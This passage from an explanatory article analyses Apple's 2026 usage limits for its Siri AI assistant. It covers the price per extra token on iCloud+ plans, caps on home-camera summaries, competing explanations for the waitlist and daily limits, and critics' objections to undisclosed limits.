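People who have not signed in to an Apple Account get their allowance back after about 24 hours. Apple probably uses a countdown for them because it has no account region to determine their time zone.

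### The price of an extra token

Apple sells the increase as part of a storage plan and does not charge separately for each request, but pdfu's figures give an approximate price. The calculation below divides the monthly price by the number of extra tokens, excluding the free base that everyone gets. It covers one device for 30 days, assumes a base of 20 tokens and gives the storage no value.

The 2 TB plan costs $9.99 a month and gives 80 extra tokens a day, or 2,400 over 30 days. That works out to about 0.42 cents per extra token.

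| Plan | Extra tokens a day | Extra tokens in 30 days | Price per extra token | Price of a two-token search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | 20 | 600 | 0.50 cents | 1.00 cent |
| 2 TB | 80 | 2,400 | 0.42 cents | 0.83 cents |
| 6 TB | 180 | 5,400 | 0.56 cents | 1.11 cents |
| 12 TB | 380 | 11,400 | 0.53 cents | 1.05 cents |

The 2 TB plan is the cheapest per token. Moving from 200 GB to 2 TB costs another $7 a month and adds 1,800 tokens, at 0.39 cents each. Moving from 2 TB to 6 TB costs another $20 and adds 3,000 tokens, at 0.67 cents each. From 6 TB to 12 TB, the price of each additional token falls to 0.50 cents.

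These are minimum prices because they assume that the subscriber uses every extra token every day, which most people won't do. Someone who needs only 10 extra tokens a day, or 300 a month, would pay about 1 cent per token on the 200 GB plan, 3.3 cents on the 2 TB plan and 20 cents on the 12 TB plan. The smallest eligible plan is the best choice for that person, even though the 2 TB plan has a lower price per token in the table.

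The prices also depend on the unconfirmed base. If Apple doubled it to 40 tokens, every price in the table would halve, but the order of the plans would stay the same. Devices and family members share the same pool, so adding more would not change the price of an extra token, but it would make the subscriber more likely to use the whole pool.

Treating the storage as worthless overstates the price of the tokens for many customers. A person who already pays for 2 TB to store photos gets the 80 extra tokens at no extra charge. For someone on the 50 GB plan, moving up to 200 GB costs only $2 more, or 0.33 cents per extra token. The subscription also raises the other limits. Across all four categories in pdfu's figures, the 2 TB plan adds 160 tokens a day at about 0.21 cents each, though few people would use up every category.

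Someone who also owns a qualifying Mac may not need to pay, because the Mac's free allowance is as large as the increase that the 200 GB plan provides.

### Home cameras

Apple limits the AI features for security cameras in its Home app differently, by iCloud+ storage plan. MacRumors' *iPhone Users Who Pay for 2TB+ of iCloud Storage* (2026) reported in July that subscribers would need at least the 2 TB plan. According to the article, the features describe clips, let people search their recordings and pick out noteworthy moments. They work with HomeKit Secure Video, Apple's system for recording camera footage to iCloud.

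In its September support article, Apple limited features such as video summaries to one camera on the 2 TB plan, two on the 6 TB plan and five on the 12 TB plan. People with the 200 GB plan can get more Siri AI requests but no camera summaries, and Apple offers no free allowance for trying the summaries.

AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence HomeKit Secure Video summaries cost up to $60 per month* (2026) found the summaries very useful but said buyers would have to really want them. If the storage is again given no value, summaries cost $9.99 a month for one camera, about $15 per camera for two and about $12 per camera for five. Adding a second camera raises the monthly bill by $20. A household with three would need the 12 TB plan, at about $20 per camera.

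A cap on cameras may suit this feature better than a cap on requests alone, because a camera can record clips automatically all day. A camera at a busy front door could use up a daily allowance before the owner came home. Apple says it may change how many cameras each plan supports.

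## Why Apple limited access, and the objections

Apple has given one reason for the daily limits, that they "ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". The closest it has come to explaining the waitlist is on its support page, which since November has reserved the waitlist for periods of high demand, as AppleInsider reported. Other explanations are inferences, mostly by journalists and analysts, who suspect that Apple was short of servers, that the assistant wasn't finished, or that Apple wanted more people to pay for iCloud+.

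Each motive would have led Apple to handle the restrictions differently.

| | If servers were scarce | If the assistant was unfinished | If Apple wanted subscribers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Ends when capacity catches up, returns in a surge | Lasts until quality improves | Serves little purpose | Apple stopped using it routinely in November but may bring it back |
| Daily limit | Tight at first, looser later | Serves little purpose | Loose until people can pay, then tighter | Reportedly falls from 320 to 20 in the update that starts paid increases |
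| Paid plans | Limit even subscribers | Wait for a better assistant | Go on sale as widely as possible | Stop at 20 times the free limit, with no Siri AI increase in several markets |

None of these motives explains why Siri AI is missing from iPhones in the EU and mainland China, where Apple blames regulation.

### Whether Apple had enough servers

According to the capacity argument, Apple let people in gradually and capped how much each could ask for because it could not predict how heavily they would use its servers and could not add machines quickly. On 8 June, hours before Apple announced the assistant, van Genabith (2026) wrote in *Neue Siri* that Apple might lack the capacity to serve everyone and might need a waitlist. 9to5Mac later inferred that Apple had used the beta testers' queue to work out how many servers it would need.

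Reports from before the launch seem to conflict on whether Apple had enough server capacity. In March, MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026), summarising an article in the technology publication The Information, reported that Apple was using only about 10 percent of its Private Cloud Compute capacity on average and that some of the servers were still in warehouses. eWeek's *Siri’s Upgrade Could Depend on Google’s Infrastructure*, also citing The Information, reported that Apple's cloud needs were starting to outgrow its capacity.

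Both can be true because Apple's servers used chips it had designed for consumer devices, which were poorly suited to running large models like Gemini. heise online's *Siri could move to Google Cloud* also reported that Apple's AI servers were underused but that the Gemini-based Siri probably wouldn't run on them.

The 10 percent average also overstates the spare capacity at busy times. If demand in the busiest hour was three times the average, Apple would have been using 30 percent of its capacity in that hour, and demand would have had to grow only about 3.3 times to use all of it. A much more capable Siri could plausibly have caused that much growth.

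Apple turned to Google for the rest. In January, the two companies had announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would draw on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). According to MacRumors, Apple then asked Google to look into setting up servers for Siri in its data centres. This was a big change for Apple, which had kept its AI engineers off Google's cloud for years over privacy. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, had repeatedly vetoed using it before Google changed its security systems in 2023. Just before the June conference, *Report details Apple's plan to use Nvidia chips for the Gemini-powered Siri* (Mendes, 2026) described a plan to run some Siri requests on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud. Apple confirmed the arrangement days later.

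CIO Dive (2026) interpreted the expansion as an attempt to get more computing power. Apple said it was for handling the most demanding kinds of work, and did not say that it was short of machines. InfoQ (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed how much capacity Google had committed or what Apple was paying for it. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare Apple's supply of servers with the demand for them.

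Apple ties both the waitlist and the daily limits to demand, which is consistent with a shortage of computing capacity or the fear of one. In Shortcuts, it offers a small free allowance for AFM 3 Cloud, which runs on Apple's own chips, but reserves AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Google's machines, for people with the 200 GB plan or a larger one. That would make sense if Google's machines were scarcer or more expensive.

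But eWeek warned in August that a waitlist doesn't prove a shortage. A company with plenty of servers might still admit people slowly in case its forecasts were wrong.

The reported cut in the limit is harder to explain by a shortage of servers. If Apple had been short of servers, it would have had most reason to set a tight limit in September, when it knew least about demand. Instead it seems to have allowed 320 calls a day in October and planned to lower the limit after the queue had gone. Apple may have expected many more users by then, since it had added five languages and Christmas was coming. In that case, it would have had to choose between making new users wait and lowering everyone's limit.

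### Whether the assistant was ready

By admitting people slowly, a company can fix some of an unfinished assistant's mistakes before most customers see them. The internal "beta" and "preview" labels that Gurman reported support this explanation. Gotechtor's *Apple’s Biggest Siri Upgrade in Years Could Arrive With a Frustrating Limitation* called such a label unusual for a feature headed to hundreds of millions of devices. Apple also had reason to be careful because it had just settled a lawsuit over its previous Siri promises.

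Apple had limited access before, using a waitlist for the first Apple Intelligence features in 2024. 9to5Mac said Apple did this to avoid inaccurate or unexpected results and to avoid overloading its servers.

In November, early reviews of HomeView, Apple's new home display, found that Siri AI still failed at some basic tasks, according to Gizchina. By then, Apple had already stopped routinely using the waitlist but had kept the beta label. If Apple had been holding people back until the assistant improved, it would more likely have dropped the waitlist and the label together.

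A daily limit also doesn't protect anyone from bad answers. The assistant is as likely to get a person's first ten questions wrong as the next ten, and Apple is selling more access to the same assistant. The state of the product can explain the label, the opt-in and perhaps some of the early caution with the queue, but not the limits or the paid plans.

### Whether Apple wanted more subscribers

The revenue argument is that people who come to rely on Siri AI will pay when they run out of requests. Apple already sells iCloud+ to many of them, so it only has to set the free limit low enough for heavy users to reach. Velasco wrote that Apple was looking to "cash in" on the assistant. MacRumors saw both the limits and Daryanani's idea of adding more AI features to Apple's subscriptions as another way for Apple to earn services revenue.

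The timing supports this. MacRumors reported on 9 June that Apple linked extra use to iCloud+ when it first mentioned limits, before the public had tried the new features. Apple had therefore decided to offer paid plans before any rush in September. If the beta figures are right, the same update lowers the free limit and lets people buy a higher one.

A lower limit can reduce server load or lead people to buy subscriptions, but the more people subscribe, the less the load falls. The table below uses an invented group of 100 people with one device each. In the last column, the regular users buy the 200 GB plan and the heavy users buy the 2 TB plan.

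| Group | Calls each person wants per day | Total with a limit of 320 | Total with a limit of 20 | Total if those who run out subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 light users | 5 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 8 regular users | 40 | 320 | 160 | 320 |
| 2 heavy users | 200 | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Everyone | | 1,170 | 650 | 970 |

The lower limit is about 94 percent smaller, but it cuts the load on the servers by only 44 percent because the 90 light users never reach it. If the other ten subscribe, the load falls by just 17 percent and Apple collects $43.90 a month. A company that simply had too few servers would prefer the 44 percent cut, while one that mainly wanted heavy users to cover their own costs would be satisfied with the 17 percent cut and the subscription revenue, which it could spend on more servers.

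Other facts fit the revenue argument less well. Apple gives existing subscribers the increase without raising their price, although this may also discourage them from cancelling. It also refuses to sell more Siri AI use in some countries, including the UK, though a company that only wanted subscribers would have little cause to turn customers away. There may be a legal or technical obstacle, but AppleInsider noted that Apple gave no reason.

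It's also unclear whether Apple profits from the extra use. Cook told analysts in July that the balance between the cost of Siri AI and the income from upgrades was still uncertain. That sounds more like Apple is trying to recover costs than earn a known margin, though a chief executive has good reason to be vague about margins with investors.

Limited server capacity seems to be the better explanation for the waitlist, while a desire to sell subscriptions seems to better explain the timing of the lower limit. The two motives overlap because servers cost money. Apple could have been sincere about reliability and still have seen the limits as a reason for people to upgrade.

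### A limit without a number

Writers who cover Apple complain most often about secrecy. After reading the November support article, Stephen Hackett asked what the limits were and answered, "Who knows!" AppleInsider called the free amount "quite vague". Simon Balac of Gizchina accepted that Apple should charge for heavy use, since servers cost money, but thought it unfair to hide the numbers. Beta testers had made a similar complaint about the queue. In *Siri waitlist*, one complained of "little to no communication" and wanted Apple to run the queue fairly and consistently.

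Apple could reply that any single number would mislead people. The limit changes with demand, and some requests need more server work than others, so a limit of "20" might allow 20 questions or only six. The multiples are also useful to someone who has already reached the limit. A person who usually runs out after eight requests can expect about 16 from a plan that doubles the allowance. Gizchina similarly advised people to watch how fast they use up the free allowance before paying for more.

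This doesn't help people who haven't reached the limit yet, or who want to compare iCloud+ with another company's AI subscription before buying. Apple also promises only "up to" each multiple. It could publish a guaranteed minimum and still allow more on days when demand is low, or show people how much of their allowance is left. Apple already gives exact numbers for home cameras, though it reserves the right to change them.

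Federico Viticci wasn't surprised by the limits, because the rest of the AI industry also caps the use of models that run in the cloud. That is a fair defence of having a limit, but not of hiding its size. Balac reported that Samsung was building its own private cloud for its Galaxy AI features, and would also have to decide how open to be about any limits.

### Restricting a feature after selling the phone

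Balac also objected that Apple had promoted Siri AI as a headline feature of iOS 27 and then required an iCloud upgrade for the full version. In a Reddit discussion quoted by iMore, u/Jamie00003 similarly wondered what the extra money spent on hardware was for, and u/wl-hung called metered limits "so un-Apple".

In Apple's defence, it announced the limits before iOS 27 came out, and anyone who bought one of the phones it introduced on 9 September could have known about them. Also, the price of a phone covers its processor but not the servers, which Apple has to pay for as long as people use them.

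The defence is weaker for earlier buyers. Apple promised a more personal Siri in 2024, and people who bought an iPhone 16 that autumn could not have known about a limit Apple announced two years later. Even in September, Apple did not say how high the limit would be. People who tried the assistant in October apparently had 320 calls a day, so they learned little about how it would work with 20.

Another Reddit user, u/rockinadios, asked why there should be any limit when requests can run on the device. Many can, and those don't count towards the limit. But when someone reaches the limit, Apple pauses advanced requests instead of passing them to the phone's own models. For some requests, such as summarising a short note, a weaker answer from the phone might be better than none, though the smaller models would probably struggle with multi-step tasks.

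Neither the settlement over Siri's delay nor the dispute over the EU's Digital Markets Act concerns these limits.

### Whether the limit is generous

Apple calls the free limit for Siri AI "generous". Balac thought 20 tokens would probably be enough for people who mostly use Siri for alarms and music, but tight for anyone expecting the smarter assistant Apple promoted. Mahmoud Itani, writing for Macworld, ran out after a few light tasks on a paid plan, which suggests that ordinary use can reach the limit.

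Many people may never notice the limit. One Reddit user, u/AnonHondaBoiz, wrote, "I'd be mad about this if I used Siri", and others in the discussion said they used it mainly for timers and alarms. Another, u/jugalator, doubted that people used Siri often enough to run out. Apple doesn't count simple commands toward the limit, and someone who only sets timers loses nothing even after reaching it.

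iMore cautioned that the discussion was not a representative survey. It also suggested that a smarter Siri could make the allowances feel much smaller. People formed the habit of using Siri for timers when it could do little else. If Siri AI works well, they will ask it for more, and the habits of 2026 will be a poor guide to how many requests they need. A limit that seems generous to someone who rarely uses the assistant could become a nuisance once they start to rely on it.

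A small allowance may also stop people from finding out what the assistant can do. New users learn mostly by trying things that might not work, but people who know that each question counts toward a hidden limit may save their questions for important tasks.

### Rationing a weak assistant

Viticci found it funny that people had to worry about limits on models he considered far behind the best. He imagined users begging John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, to reset their Siri limits, as people already beg Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI. On Reddit, u/marniman wrote, "If you’re gonna meter your AI usage, at least make your AI actually work." Several others described slow responses or said they had gone back to the older Siri.

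A weak answer still takes up server time, because that time depends on the size of the model and the work it does, not on how the answer compares with a rival's. A poor assistant may even need more server time for each task, because people repeat or rephrase requests that fail. Siri AI can also search a user's messages and act in their apps, so a ranking of the models doesn't fully measure how useful it is on an iPhone.

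The objection is stronger against the paid plans, because a subscriber who gets a wrong answer loses part of an allowance they paid for, as well as the little time a free user would lose. Gizchina called asking people to pay for more of an assistant that stumbles a hard sell. The refund that pdfu found in the beta would return tokens for simple requests, not for failed ones. Refunding failures would be difficult, because Apple would have to identify wrong answers without keeping the questions, and people could report good answers as bad to get more free use.
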